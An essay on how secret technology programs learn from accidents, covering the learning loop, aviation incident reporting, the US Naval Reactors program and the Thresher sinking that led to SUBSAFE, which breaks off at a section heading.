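# Safety learning in secret technology programs: what separated the good from the bad, and how frontier AI developers compare

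## What safety learning is and why secrecy threatens it

Safety learning means using accidents, near misses and tests to make changes that reach everyone exposed to the same hazard and stop the failure from recurring. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, such as two aircraft passing a few meters apart. Most research on safety learning comes from industries that outsiders can observe, such as aviation, chemicals and civil nuclear power.

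A closed program is a technology program whose designs, operations and accidents stay largely hidden from the public, the press and outside experts, because the law requires it or a company prefers it. The best-known examples in the twentieth century were military nuclear and biological programs, and companies now develop advanced AI largely out of public view. Some closed programs grew steadily safer while others repeated failures that their own staff had already described, a difference that would be hard to explain if secrecy alone caused accidents.

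### The learning loop

Researchers usually describe learning from accidents as a loop. *Barriers to learning from incidents and accidents* (ESReDA, 2015), a guide from a European association of safety specialists, divides it into five steps, and *Critical Steps in Learning From Incidents* (Drupsteen, Groeneweg and Zwetsloot, 2013) divides it into eleven. Six are enough for comparing whole programs: someone notices an event, reports it, explains it, changes a design or rule, passes the change to everyone who faces the same hazard, and checks that the change works.

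The steps depend on one another, so losses multiply. Drupsteen and colleagues calculated how much an organization learns by multiplying the shares of each stage that it performs correctly. By this method, a program that completes each of six steps 90 percent of the time completes the whole loop only about 53 percent of the time (0.9 to the sixth power). A good investigation can't make up for a missing step later on. As ESReDA puts it, "Analysis is not learning," and if neither the system nor anyone's behavior changes, the organization has learned nothing.

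Suppose a relief valve sticks at one of five plants that use the same model, and a pressure vessel nearly bursts. First, an operator has to recognize the sticking as a fault rather than as normal behavior for that valve. In an open industry, people outside the plant notice problems too. A neighbor smells gas and complains, or a local doctor sees four patients with the same burns. People injured by a secret program may never find out what they were exposed to, so they have nothing specific to complain about.

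The operator then has to tell somebody. Fear of reprisal, bonuses for accident-free days, and reporting systems that never send a reply all discourage this. ESReDA found all three in ordinary industry, so they can suppress reports even without secrecy. Secrecy also takes away the option of going outside the organization. If an internal report goes nowhere, a worker in an ordinary factory can call a journalist or a lawyer, and a court can order the company to hand over its maintenance records. A worker with a security clearance risks prison for making that call.

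Someone must next work out why the valve stuck. Investigators tend to stop at the direct cause, such as the part that broke or the person who skipped a step, and miss the maintenance budget or production pressure behind it. Blame makes this worse. The political scientist Scott Sagan, who studied the safety of US nuclear weapons, wrote that the politics of blame "make learning very difficult". Independent scientists can help because they have less at stake in the answer and, if they have the data, can repeat the calculation or test the valve themselves. Without independent scientists, the people explaining an accident in a closed program often work for the people whose decisions may have led to it.

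Once a failure has been explained, the organization still has to act on the explanation, for example by installing a new valve or adopting a new rule. Organizational theorists call it single-loop learning when an organization corrects the particular fault, such as by replacing the valve. Double-loop learning also revises the assumptions that let the fault arise, which here would mean asking why the plants bought an untested valve, and it is usually more expensive. Regulators who can shut a plant and courts that award damages give operators a financial reason to act. Secrecy weakens both pressures, because a regulator without clearance cannot inspect the plant and a plaintiff without documents will struggle to prove a case.

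The other four plants still have the old valve. At this fifth step, secrecy can keep a lesson from people inside the program as well as outside it. Military programs commonly divide secrets into compartments and tell each person only what the job requires, so an engineer at the second plant may not be allowed to read the accident report from the first. Competing companies have their own reasons to keep quiet. Even where reports circulate freely, lessons are hard to transfer, because readers at another site have to work out how the event applies to their own equipment without knowing much of its context.

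Last, someone has to go back and check whether the new valves are in place and working. Organizations seem to be weakest at this step. Drupsteen and colleagues surveyed Dutch safety professionals in seven sectors, including chemicals, construction and transport, and found from 303 complete responses that the most learning was lost at the evaluation stage. The result is only suggestive, because respondents were giving opinions of their own employers and at most about 30 percent of those invited responded. But these firms worked under ordinary Dutch law and inspection, whereas people outside a closed program usually cannot tell whether anyone went back to check.

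### An open industry for contrast

Civil aviation is the usual example of an industry that shares safety lessons, but it had to build a way to share them after a disaster. In December 1974 TWA Flight 514 flew into a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, after the pilots and air traffic control misunderstood each other. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. The United pilots told their company, which completed the second step of the loop, but no mechanism existed for the fifth, telling other airlines (Hooey 2021, *Aviation Safety Reporting System*).

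Sixteen months after the crash, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, and the space agency NASA set up a shared reporting system. The FAA pays for it, and NASA, which has no power to discipline pilots, runs it. Two specialists read each report within three days. Staff then remove names and other identifying details and put the reports into a public database, which users search more than 21,000 times a year. When a report describes an urgent hazard, NASA alerts organizations that can act on it. By September 2017 the system had received over 1,485,000 reports, according to NASA.

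Pilots have a reason to take part. The FAA may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it waives the fine or license suspension if the breach was inadvertent, the pilot has had no violation in the previous five years and the pilot files the report within ten days. The waiver does not cover accidents or crimes. The system relies on keeping the reporter's identity secret, but it makes public what happened. In principle, a closed program could run a similar arrangement among its own staff.

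A civilian license does not guarantee that an industry learns, either. The National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident for Improving Safety* (2014) describes how TEPCO, the company that ran the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, admitted falsifying reports to its regulator in 29 cases between 1988 and 1998. The regulator was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and it relied largely on current and retired industry engineers to write its rules. The industry had outside oversight on paper, but in practice there were few outsiders who could demand the facts and act on them.

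### Four conditions and how to test for them

If openness does not guarantee learning, a closed program might also learn without it, provided something else fills the role of the missing outsiders. Four conditions could plausibly fill that role.

Internal safety authority means that people inside the program can stop or refuse work on safety grounds and do not answer to those responsible for output. This independence matters as much as the power to refuse, because a safety officer whose boss has a delivery date to meet may find it unwise to use that power.

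Candid reporting means telling people who can act on them about errors and small faults, promptly and completely, without being penalized for the report. It produces many reports. According to the National Research Council, a US nuclear power plant can log more than 100 problems in a day, most of them minor, and operators disclose small problems more willingly when they expect the regulator to treat them fairly. Small faults are worth reporting because, as Drupsteen and colleagues note, near misses and accidents have similar causes and often differ only in whether the last line of defense held.

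Technical culture covers how deep the decision-makers' expertise is and whether they habitually put requirements in writing, check work and dissent openly. It is the hardest of the four to observe from documents, because nearly every organization describes itself as rigorous.

Outside leverage is the power of anyone outside the program to obtain facts from it and make it change. An outsider may have one of these powers without the other. The power to make a program change can also fall somewhere between advice and command. *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (Offenhauer, 2009) describes a body that can send the US secretary of energy formal recommendations, which the secretary must answer but need not accept.

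The same yes-or-no questions can go to every program:

| Condition | Questions |
|---|---|
| Internal safety authority | Can a safety officer refuse new work, and has one done so? Does that officer report to someone with no responsibility for output? |
| Candid reporting | Do staff report small faults as well as accidents? Do the reports quickly reach someone who can act on them? Has anyone reported their own error and suffered no penalty? |
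| Technical culture | Do the people who make the final decision understand the hazard at a working engineer's or scientist's level? Does someone other than the author check the work against written requirements? Can a junior specialist put an objection on the record? |
| Outside leverage | Can anyone outside obtain the facts without the program's consent? Can that person or body force a change, or at least an answer? Has this happened? |

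Several of the questions cover whether anyone has used a power as well as whether it exists, because organizational theorists distinguish the procedures an organization professes from those it follows. Drupsteen and colleagues made this distinction in their survey by asking, for each step, whether the employer had formally organized it and how well it worked from day to day. If nobody has used a veto in twenty years, it may be that no unsafe proposal came up, but it is more likely that the veto does not exist in practice.

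### What counts as learning well

Three signs together indicate that a program learns well: its rate of harm falls, it does not repeat a known failure, and its lessons reach other sites with the same hazard.

Harm has to be measured as a rate, such as injuries per thousand workers or accidents per year of reactor operation, because a plant that cuts production will usually have fewer accidents even if no one there has learned anything. The number of incident reports is not a good substitute. Cooke (2003) argues in *Learning from Incidents* that encouraging more reports should lower the severity of incidents over time. A rising count may therefore be a good sign, and a nearly empty database may only mean that people have stopped reporting.

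Accident rates are also weak evidence about rare disasters. If a reactor type has run for 30 reactor-years without a severe accident, the usual 95 percent confidence limit still allows a true rate of about one every ten reactor-years. This follows from the rule of three, which puts the upper limit at roughly 3/n after n years with no event. Repeated failures therefore matter a good deal in judging a program. When an accident happens in a way that someone in the program had already described in writing, the loop has broken somewhere, and it is often possible to find the step that failed. The third sign, that lessons spread between sites, can be checked in dated documents, which show whether a design change at one site was later made at the others.

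### The cases and the limits of the record

The evidence comes from six historical cases: the US Navy's reactors; its program for keeping submarine hulls watertight; the biological weapons laboratories at Camp Detrick in Maryland; the plants that made US nuclear weapons material for the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) and later the Department of Energy (DOE); the Soviet RBMK power reactors; and the outside oversight that Congress added to the US plants after 1988. All involved hazards that could kill many people, and all kept much of their work secret. They are useful to compare because their records differ. They are not a random sample, and five of the six are American, partly because the United States has released more of its files.

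The record includes only what governments declassified or insiders leaked, so a program that still hides its accidents will look safer than one that has opened its archives. Much of the record on the US weapons plants emerged in the late 1980s, when, according to Offenhauer, the waning arms race weakened the case for secrecy.

Criticality accidents, which are unplanned nuclear chain reactions, show how large the error can be. Scientists at the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico published a catalog of them in 1967 and revised it in 1989. After the Cold War they began working with Russian colleagues, and the next edition, *A Review of Criticality Accidents* (McLaughlin, Monahan and colleagues, 2000), lists 22 such accidents at plants that process nuclear material, 13 of them Russian. Twenty of the 22 had happened by the end of 1978, but the 1989 edition, which covered US and British plants,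 could have described at most eight of those 20.

### Reactivity and the dollar

Two of the cases involve reactor behavior that engineers describe in a unit called the dollar. A reactor runs on a chain reaction in which a neutron splits an atom of fuel, the atom releases two or three more neutrons, and some of these split other atoms. When each split, or fission, causes on average exactly one more, power holds steady and the reactor is "critical", which is its normal working state. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactivity* defines reactivity as the departure from that state. Adding positive reactivity moves the reactor toward rising power, and adding negative reactivity moves it toward falling power. If k is the average number of new fissions that each fission causes, reactivity equals (k − 1)/k.

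How dangerous it is for k to exceed 1 by a given amount depends on how quickly the neutrons appear. More than 99 percent, called prompt neutrons, appear almost instantly. In uranium-235 fuel, about 0.65 percent arrive later, after delays of up to minutes, as fragments of the split atoms decay. Operators can control a reactor only because of these delayed neutrons. If every neutron were prompt, each generation followed the last after a ten-thousandth of a second, and k were 1.001, power would grow about 22,000-fold every second. With the delayed neutrons included, the same small excess takes tens of seconds to double the power, which leaves time to move the control rods.

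One dollar is the reactivity equal to the delayed share, about 0.0065 in uranium-235 fuel and only about 0.002 in plutonium. A cent is a hundredth of that, so the excess in the example is about 15 cents. At one dollar the prompt neutrons can sustain the chain reaction on their own, which is called prompt criticality. Power can then rise by several thousand percent in less than a second, according to DOE's *Stable Period Equation* (1993), a page from a training handbook. According to the same page, nothing abrupt happens to the neutrons at exactly one dollar, and a reactor even approaching that point is likely to be damaged. In normal operation, reactivity changes in power reactors usually stay within about 20 cents either way.

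## US naval reactors: safety built into every engineering decision

Naval Reactors is the US government office responsible for the nuclear plants that power the Navy's submarines and aircraft carriers. Admiral Hyman Rickover founded it in 1948 and ran it for 34 years. It keeps most of its technical requirements secret, and no outside agency licenses its reactors. By 2003 it had put 27 reactor designs into 210 ships and run them for more than 5,400 reactor-years, by its own account without a reactor accident. Of the six historical cases, it has the strongest claim to have learned well about safety while working in secret.

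NASA wanted to adopt Naval Reactors' methods, and in July 2003 it published the fullest public description of them (NASA, 2003). It had begun studying the Navy's submarine programs in August 2002 and paused for about ten weeks after the space shuttle Columbia disintegrated on February 1, 2003, killing its crew.

### One office from design to disposal

The office belongs jointly to the Navy and DOE, and earlier belonged to the Navy and the AEC. Its director is a four-star admiral who serves for eight years, the longest fixed term in the US military. President Reagan set the term by executive order in 1982, when Rickover retired, and Congress later wrote it into law. The director works within the Navy command that builds and maintains ships but can take reactor matters straight to the secretary of the Navy.

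Naval Reactors handles the research, design, construction, crew training, operation, repair and disposal of reactor plants. A separate Navy authority protects the submarine's hull against flooding. When a valve in a reactor plant is faulty, the people who receive the report also control the valve's design and the operating manual on every ship that carries it, so they don't have to persuade another company or agency to act on the lesson.

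Headquarters is small for the range of its work. In 2003, NASA counted about 380 people there, 300 of them engineers, and another 240 in field offices at laboratories, shipyards and contractors' plants. The number of engineers may be too high, since two months later the program's deputy director, Thomas Beckett, put the technical staff at roughly half of the 380. He was testifying at the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's *Public Meeting* (2003), where the board, which advises DOE on its weapons plants, was looking for methods DOE might copy. Two government-owned laboratories, Bettis near Pittsburgh and Knolls near Schenectady, New York, do much of the detailed engineering. Contractors run both laboratories, which do no unrelated work.

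### How one decision moves through the system

According to NASA's description of the process, if engineers at Bettis want to change a seal in a coolant pump, they write a recommendation without first asking headquarters what it would accept, because the laboratory is supposed to give its own judgment. Specialists in every related field at the laboratory review the recommendation. If one of them disagrees, it must include the objection and explain why the engineers did not adopt it. An objection about reactor safety also goes to the laboratory's general manager. The engineers send copies of the recommendation to both headquarters and Knolls. No one may take an official action by email, and a telephone call counts only once someone has written it down.

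At headquarters, the recommendation goes to the "cognizant engineer", the person responsible for that component. The cognizant engineer holds the lowest of four levels of authority, below the group head, the section head and the director. The engineer collects comments, consults more experienced colleagues, often goes back to the laboratory with questions, and then writes a reply that approves the change, approves it with comments or rejects it.

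The reply next circulates for concurrence, the rule that every affected technical specialist must agree in writing before anyone acts. For a pump seal, the list might include the engineers responsible for pumps, fluid systems, materials and reactor safety, along with the project officer for the ships involved. The author draws up the list, but people who receive only a copy can ask to add themselves or others. The author circulates a best attempt at a final letter, and the admiral gets a pink copy as soon as it is written, so he can read what a junior engineer thinks before more senior people have had much chance to soften it. If he questions the letter, it goes no further until someone, usually the author and the section head, has cleared it with him.

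Each reviewer must judge whether the action is sound in their own discipline and whether it is suitable overall. A materials specialist who approves the metal but has a doubt about the pump must say so. Engineers who disagree first try to settle the matter themselves, then bring in their section heads. If that fails, the objectors write a dissent, and the admiral considers it alongside the proposal before deciding or ordering more analysis. An author who changes the letter substantially must return to everyone who has already agreed. When a change would significantly affect how crews run the plant, people with current experience at sea also review it, and a ship may try the new procedure before the rest of the fleet gets it. Headquarters expects the laboratories and shipyards to object to any ruling they think is technically wrong.

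At the 2003 hearing, a staff member of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board asked why all this did not cause a huge bottleneck. Storm Kauffman, the program's director of reactor safety and analysis, answered that the program's staff handled urgent fleet problems first and, when time was short, sometimes chose a more cautious measure than later proved necessary. Earlier that year they had spent about 36 hours evaluating a suspect circuit, restricted how crews could operate the plant, and then worked overtime on a permanent repair.

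Headquarters also saves itself work by rarely granting waivers. It sets requirements that it believes everyone can meet, and usually rewrites any that prove too narrow. By NASA's own description, the shuttle program's requirements were closer to goals, its managers knew they could not meet some of them, and the program manager signed a waiver for each departure. Over time, that practice can lead people to see departures from the rules as normal.

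### A safety section without a veto

Naval Reactors headquarters had a Reactor Safety and Analysis section, but NASA found that it had no veto. It was "one of many equals", and disputes over safety went up to the admiral by the same route as any other technical dispute. The section analyzed hypothetical accidents, followed problems at civilian reactors and gave advice. If the writer of a letter thought it involved safety, the letter either needed the section's concurrence or was copied to the section. Safety committees at the two laboratories could comment on proposals but not approve or reject them.

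The program reasoned that engineers who can rely on a safety office will leave safety to it. Rickover held that responsibility "can only reside and inhere in a single individual" and that someone who delegated it still had it. The engineer who wrote the letter on the pump seal therefore remained responsible for the seal's safety, whoever else signed. The safety section could still refuse to agree, like any other section on the concurrence list, and force the question up to the admiral.

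NASA's shuttle program had a safety manager, safety offices at its main centers, an anonymous reporting system and several outside review bodies, and it still lost two shuttles and their crews. That does not make safety offices useless. NASA notes that naval reactors have large safety margins and their faults tend to develop slowly, while a shuttle failure can quickly become a catastrophe. NASA's team also recommended stronger independent engineering and safety organizations, and suggested the Navy's hull-safety program as a possible model for checking compliance.

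### What the program was independent of

The head of the safety section at Naval Reactors answered to an admiral who also had to deliver working propulsion plants, so the section did not have internal safety authority in the strict sense. Only the organization as a whole had any independence, which protected it from some pressures more than others.

Naval Reactors' oversight was strongest over the fleet and the shipyards. Its field representatives report to the director, not to the managers of the sites where they work, and can stop an unsafe job. Kauffman told the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board that if a representative shuts down a training reactor, operators need the director's agreement to restart it. He said this seldom happened because sites preferred to stop work themselves. When a new ship tests its reactor, a group from the shipyard, the crew, the design laboratory and the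 field office must agree unanimously on test decisions, and any member can halt an operation that looks unsafe. The director personally authorizes the first chain reaction and directly supervises the plant's first sea trials.

The contractors that run the laboratories also have little to gain from rushing. Naval Reactors sets their fee in advance according to the amount of work and pays no bonuses, so their main financial interest is getting the contract renewed after five or ten years. Shipbuilding contracts, however, do reward and penalize performance on cost and schedule, as Beckett acknowledged. Suppliers of key components typically work for a fixed price, so they have a reason to keep costs down, although the program picks the government inspectors who watch critical suppliers and directs the inspectors' technical work.

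Protection from budget pressure is harder to establish. NASA accepted that Naval Reactors keeps cost and schedule from affecting safety by managing its own projects. Beckett was less categorical, telling the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board that the program had to do more with less like everyone else, and that the safest reactor is one that is shut down, which is "not very productive". His example was S1W, a land-based prototype from the early 1950s. Its builders had fitted so many interlocks (devices that shut a reactor down or block an action when something looks wrong) that it could not run, so Rickover disabled some of them. The decision seems to have been sound, but Rickover was responsible for both safety and getting the reactor to work, and he didn't need anyone outside the program to agree.

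### The people who make the decisions

The system relies heavily on the judgment of the director and a few hundred engineers, so they need to be good. According to NASA, every manager at headquarters had technical training, including the head of public communications. The program hires most of its engineers straight from college, and the director interviews every candidate. Recruits spend six months at a reactor engineering school and commit to five years, after which the program asks the best to stay. Officers at headquarters wear civilian clothes so that an ensign can argue with a captain who knows less about materials.

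The reactor operators also train for longer than their civilian counterparts. The General Accounting Office (GAO, 1991), which audits federal programs for Congress, reviewed the program's laboratories and land-based reactors. It found that a shift supervisor at one of the Navy's training reactors needed a technical degree and then at least five years of training, while the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) required a high school diploma and four years of experience and training for the same job at a commercial plant.

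Rickover wanted staff to argue for opposing views as forcefully as for their own, and to do it in writing: "Nothing so sharpens the thought process as writing down one's arguments." Managers are supposed to seek out objections if nobody offers any. Admiral Frank Bowman, the director in 2003, told his staff that he was uncomfortable making an important decision without hearing a differing opinion. Engineers also write "Why?" documents that record the reasons for a technical choice, so that someone who wants to change the design thirty years later can understand it first.

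The interviews, the school and the written dissents are better evidence of this culture than Rickover's sayings because an outsider with access could check them. But NASA's team does not report how often people dissented or how often they won.

### Reporting blown fuses

Naval Reactors requires ships and sites to report any departure from normal operation, including unexpected behavior by equipment or people. They must also propose a way to prevent the event from happening again. Engineers at headquarters review the proposal, the director receives a copy, and other units receive the report so they can take the same precaution.

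The program sorts problems by severity into incidents, near misses and minor deficiencies. After an incident, the ship's captain or the head of the facility must write directly to the director. A near miss typically gets a formal management review. Events too small to report to headquarters still get a local inquiry, and outside examiners later review those inquiries to judge whether the crew can find its own faults. Future captains hear one instructor talk about millions of curies of radioactivity and then another about trillionths of a curie, to teach them that small leaks matter.

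After an event, managers quickly gather the people involved to establish what happened. NASA reports that these meetings focus only on facts, not blame. After the most significant events, senior managers usually join a second meeting to look for underlying causes and decide how to check later that the remedy worked. Ordinary firms often neglect this check, which is the last step of the learning loop. Headquarters also asks each site to assess itself before an audit and criticizes any site that missed one of its own problems, which gives managers a reason to find faults before the auditors do.

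Bad news can reach the admiral through direct contact as well as through reports. About 40 people report directly to him. The heads of field offices and of the main contractors speak to him privately and write to him at least every two weeks. Captains write every three months, or monthly while their ship is in for maintenance. Kauffman compared the result to a race in which everyone tries to be first to pass on a problem. A manager has little to gain by withholding bad news that the admiral is about to hear from someone else.

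GAO tested part of this system in 1990 and 1991. Nine land-based prototype reactors had produced over 12,000 incident reports in 247 reactor-years, or nearly one a week for each reactor. The auditors read more than 1,700 of them. Most described trivial events such as blown fuses, loose wires and mistakes by students, and none described an accident that had damaged fuel. In one report, a student removed the wrong fuses, the reactor shut itself down as designed, and the student got more training. In another, a worker entered the reactor compartment without one of his two radiation meters.

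The auditors selected every report since January 1988, every report on certain safety systems or possible environmental risks, and every report since 1983 that Naval Reactors itself had rated as slightly more significant. This sample favored serious events, which makes the result more reassuring, although the auditors relied on the program's own judgment for the ratings. They also found that field offices had conducted 919 formal audits in three years, and that inspectors at the Idaho site had recorded 199 radiological deficiencies in one month, nearly all of them minor. Keeping so many records of its own mistakes suggests that the program was not just trying to look good on paper.

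### Lessons from outside

Naval Reactors also studies accidents outside its own program. Its courses cover Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and the fatal explosion of SL-1, a small Army reactor. Since 1996 Knolls has run a three-hour seminar on the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up in 1986 after a seal failed in one of its booster rockets. The seminar covers the engineering, the decision to launch, and how managers can draw out minority opinions. By May 2003 more than 5,000 people in the program had taken it. Fifteen senior NASA managers attended the 143rd session that month, and NASA conceded that it had no comparable recurring training for its project managers. The closed program could learn from these accidents because other investigators had published their findings.

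The laboratories also read the NRC's bulletins on faulty equipment in civilian plants. According to GAO, Bettis checked 360 such documents between January 1988 and August 1990 and found 30 that applied to its reactors. When a prototype contains a component that the NRC has found unreliable, the laboratory fixes or replaces it.

The law exempts the program from NRC regulation, but Naval Reactors still asks the NRC and its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of independent experts, to review new designs. These reviews have led to changes. After the NRC objected that a prototype did not meet certain limits on the radiation it might release in an accident, Naval Reactors ordered modifications. In another case, a prototype in Idaho did not meet the civilian rule on how far a reactor must be from the public, but the NRC accepted it because almost nobody lived nearby and the emergency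 plans were adequate.

The NRC does not oversee daily operation, and it cannot order Naval Reactors to change a design. Environmental agencies inspect the laboratories and have more power over waste and pollution there. Congress can send auditors, as it did in 1990, and change the law. Outsiders therefore ordinarily have little power over the reactors themselves, and much of it depends on the program's willingness to ask for criticism and act on it.

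### How far to trust the record

Over 5,400 reactor-years without an accident is a good record, but it doesn't prove that the risk is negligible. By the rule of three, it is still compatible with a true rate as high as one accident every 1,800 reactor-years. For the 103 reactors the program had in 2003, that would mean an accident about every 17 years. If the fleet has stayed near that size, the total has since passed 7,000 reactor-years, which lowers the upper limit somewhat.

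The reactors may also be easier to keep safe than civilian ones. GAO noted that the seven prototypes then running had less combined power than one typical commercial reactor, and that crews seldom ran them at full power during training. Being built to survive combat also helps. Part of this advantage comes from the program's cautious design choices, and part from ships needing smaller reactors than power plants do.

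Most of the evidence comes from people close to the program. Kauffman, who ran the safety section, helped write NASA's description of Naval Reactors and signed a statement verifying it. NASA's team relied mainly on a few meetings, and in its report focused more on explaining how the system should work than on testing whether it works that way. One of the sympathetic questioners at the 2003 hearing, a board member, had spent 12 years as a contractor to the program.

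GAO's review is stronger evidence because the auditors had full access, brought their own nuclear engineer and wrote to more than 4,000 Knolls and subcontractor employees, inviting them to come forward outside working hours with any problems. But the review covered the laboratories and land-based prototypes, not the ships. The 247 reactor-years at those sites amount to less than 5 percent of the total that the program reported in 2003.

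Secrecy makes independent checking difficult even when nobody is hiding anything. Federal law restricts the release of information about the design, operation, maintenance and repair of naval reactor plants, including some that is unclassified. GAO read thousands of classified documents and picked out 11 that seemed not to need protection. The program's classifiers agreed to declassify six and downgraded two more. One of the classified incident reports described a mild electric shock from a vending machine. GAO found no pattern of using classification to conceal failures, and many unclassified documents described spills and contamination. But it thought the secrecy had contributed to public mistrust.

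More recent figures from the program are also favorable. *Occupational Safety, Health, and Occupational Medicine Report* (Mueller, Gang and Petit, 2026) gives an injury and illness rate of 0.73 cases per 200,000 hours worked in 2025, compared with 2.6 for US industry in general in 2024. It reports no work-related deaths at the program's DOE sites in 40 years. These figures cover ordinary workplace hazards at laboratories and training sites, not reactor safety at sea. The program also interprets a fall in near misses over nearly 20 years as a sign of progress. The low injury rate supports that interpretation, though people may also be reporting less.

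### Known lapses and how they surfaced

Outside reviews of the program have sometimes begun with complaints from insiders. GAO (1980) examined 17 allegations by two former instructors at the program's training reactor in Windsor, Connecticut, including claims that valves leaked radioactive water and that frequent malfunctions shut the plant down. Further allegations, about Knolls, led the chairman of a House subcommittee to request an investigation in August 1989, which resulted in the 1991 review. The auditors found no basis for the claim that conditions at Knolls were unsafe, but they did find old landfills and contaminated buildings that still needed attention, as well as one serious lapse.

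Over three months in 1986, Navy personnel removing asbestos at a Knolls reactor site breathed air with more asbestos than federal limits allowed. Naval Reactors convened a five-member board, which blamed fundamental weaknesses in how Knolls planned and controlled asbestos work. Knolls then rebuilt its asbestos program on the model of its radiation controls, and an internal assessment six months later found that it met federal standards. The Pittsburgh field office considered a similar review at Bettis but decided that recent checks there had already covered the same problems. By April 1991, according to GAO's *Nuclear Health and Safety* (1991), the program had approved $68 million to remove or stabilize asbestos at all its facilities over ten years. The response followed the learning loop closely, but the lapse showed that the program's discipline about radiation had not automatically spread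 to other hazards.

The case of the submarine USS Hampton is more troubling because it involved the reporting system itself. Crews regularly test the water that cools the reactor, since bad chemistry can corrode the pipes. StrategyPage (2007) reported in October that the Navy had relieved the Hampton's captain after discovering that sailors had skipped daily tests for more than a month and filled in the records afterward. A later Navy investigation found that the falsification went back to November 2006. It also found that crew members had cheated on exams for officer advancement, according to the Associated Press story *11 Aboard Navy Sub Disciplined for Fraud, Cheating*. The Navy disciplined eleven officers and sailors and dismissed the chief engineer as well as the captain. It found no damage to the reactor core.

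A supervisor and then the captain were supposed to check the daily tests, so several layers of review failed at once. Each relied at least partly on the same records, and a false entry can look exactly like a true one. The program's heavy emphasis on personal responsibility may even have given the crew a reason to hide a missed test, though the published accounts do not establish a motive. The Navy eventually found the falsification and published its findings, but by then the false entries went back almost a year.

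## The US submarine hull-safety program: a separate authority created after a disaster

On April 10, 1963, the nuclear submarine USS Thresher sank on a deep-dive test about 220 miles east of Cape Cod, killing all 129 people aboard. It had just spent nine months at the Portsmouth Naval Shipyard in Maine. The Navy responded with a program called SUBSAFE, which covers the parts of a submarine that keep the sea out, most of which are outside Naval Reactors' responsibility. Naval Reactors expects every engineer to look after safety, whereas SUBSAFE also has an office whose main job is to check other people's work.

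### What the inquiry thought happened

According to Invention & Technology's *What Sank The Thresher?*, the five officers on the Navy's court of inquiry heard 120 witnesses over eight weeks, mostly behind closed doors. Their report, the U.S. Navy's *Record of Proceedings of a Court of Inquiry* (1963), concludes that seawater probably entered the engine room through a hole two to five inches wide. An electrical fault then shut down the reactor, so the submarine could no longer drive itself to the surface. At 9:13 a.m. the crew told their escort ship that they had "minor difficulties" and were trying to blow compressed air into the ballast tanks to push out water and make the boat lighter. The hull collapsed five minutes later.

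By the court's figures, a four-inch hole at 700 feet lets in about 32 tons of water a minute, while blowing the tanks could expel about 12 tons. The blowing system probably also failed. When the court had the system tested on a sister submarine, moisture in the expanding air froze on strainers in the pipes and blocked them within about 30 seconds. The Navy had previously tested these systems only for a few seconds at shallow depth, according to an article from the U.S. Naval Institute, a professional association. The Thresher could reportedly dive to 1,300 feet, nearly twice as deep as earlier designs.

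Some specialists doubt that a large pipe burst. A volunteer research team studied files that the Navy released after a 2019 lawsuit. In another U.S. Naval Institute article, the team argued that the escort ship picked up the sound of the hull collapsing but not of major flooding. The team thinks smaller leaks and a failure to pump out enough water made the boat too heavy. The Navy stands by its 1963 conclusions, according to The Independent. Both accounts include a reactor shutdown and a ballast system that could not bring the submarine up.

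### Warnings that stopped at the shipyard

The court mainly suspected a silver-brazed joint, in which a melted silver alloy seals the gap between two pipes. Brazing is cheaper and quicker than welding, and the Thresher had more than 3,000 such joints in systems where a failure would be dangerous. Such joints had already failed seriously on six submarines, including the Thresher. A five-inch joint gave way on the Barbel at about 650 feet in November 1960, and a three-inch joint parted on the Skate at 600 feet under polar ice. Rickover was worried enough to replace the brazed joints in the reactor plant with welded ones, but he had no authority to change the rest of the boat.

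In August 1962 the Bureau of Ships, which oversaw the shipyards, told the Portsmouth yard to keep at least one ultrasonic testing team on the Thresher throughout its stay and to test as many joints as possible. By November 29 the team had tested 145 old joints, and 13.8 percent had failed. To test many more, workers would have had to strip insulation from the pipes, and on December 4 the yard's managers decided against it. The yard's commander knew of the decision, and the submarine's captain received a copy. Nobody told the Bureau of Ships or the captain's superiors about the decision or the test results. The submarine stayed in the yard for another four months after the decision.

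Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan, whose office was later responsible for SUBSAFE's technical standards, told Congress that the yard could have missed more than 400 substandard joints (Sullivan, 2003, *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*). He estimated this by applying the failure rate to all 3,000 joints. The estimate is rough because the team had started with the joints that were easiest to reach.

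The officers had reasons for leaving the other joints alone. Several senior ones believed a joint was sound if it had survived about 40 dives to full depth, a series of explosive shock tests and a pressure test in the yard. But joints on other submarines had failed after passing pressure tests. The yard was also being pushed to finish. It had classed the ultrasonic tests as work that must not delay the ship, and the whole job had grown from an estimated 35,000 man-days to more than 100,000.

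No one outside the yard had the job of noticing that the results had not arrived. The court found that no organization at any level of the Navy had submarine safety as its sole responsibility, and that the Bureau of Ships audited the yards too little. Around August 1962, Portsmouth had also tested 322 joints on the submarine Skipjack and rejected 22.5 percent, but it had not reported that result to the bureau either. The Navy had understood the hazard and ordered a remedy, but it did not check whether the yard was carrying out the order.

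### What the deaths changed

Earlier floods had led to partial repairs. After the Barbel accident, Portsmouth improved its brazing but did not replace most of the joints already in the Thresher. After the Thresher sank, the Navy immediately limited how deep all its submarines could dive. According to the Naval Submarine League, the fleet commander ordered the inquiry that night, and Congress scheduled hearings within days. The Navy created SUBSAFE in June, less than two months after the sinking.

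The depth limit also reversed the burden of proof. In 1962 an inspector needed strong evidence of bad joints to justify delaying a submarine. The court wanted the limit to stay until the Navy had reassessed each boat, so officers needed evidence that a submarine was sound before they could send it deeper.

The loss also gave outsiders a reason to ask questions. Few people outside the Navy would hear about a pipe that failed under the ice, but the Navy could not hide the deaths of 129 people, 17 of them civilians. Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy took testimony in 1963 and 1964, some of it in secret. It is hard to separate the effect of this outside pressure from that of the Navy's own shock. Public access to the technical details seems to have mattered less. The Navy had built the court's recommendations into its requirements long before it began releasing the inquiry's files in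 2020, and CBS News reported that even then it blacked out the Thresher's test depth.

### A narrow program that demands proof

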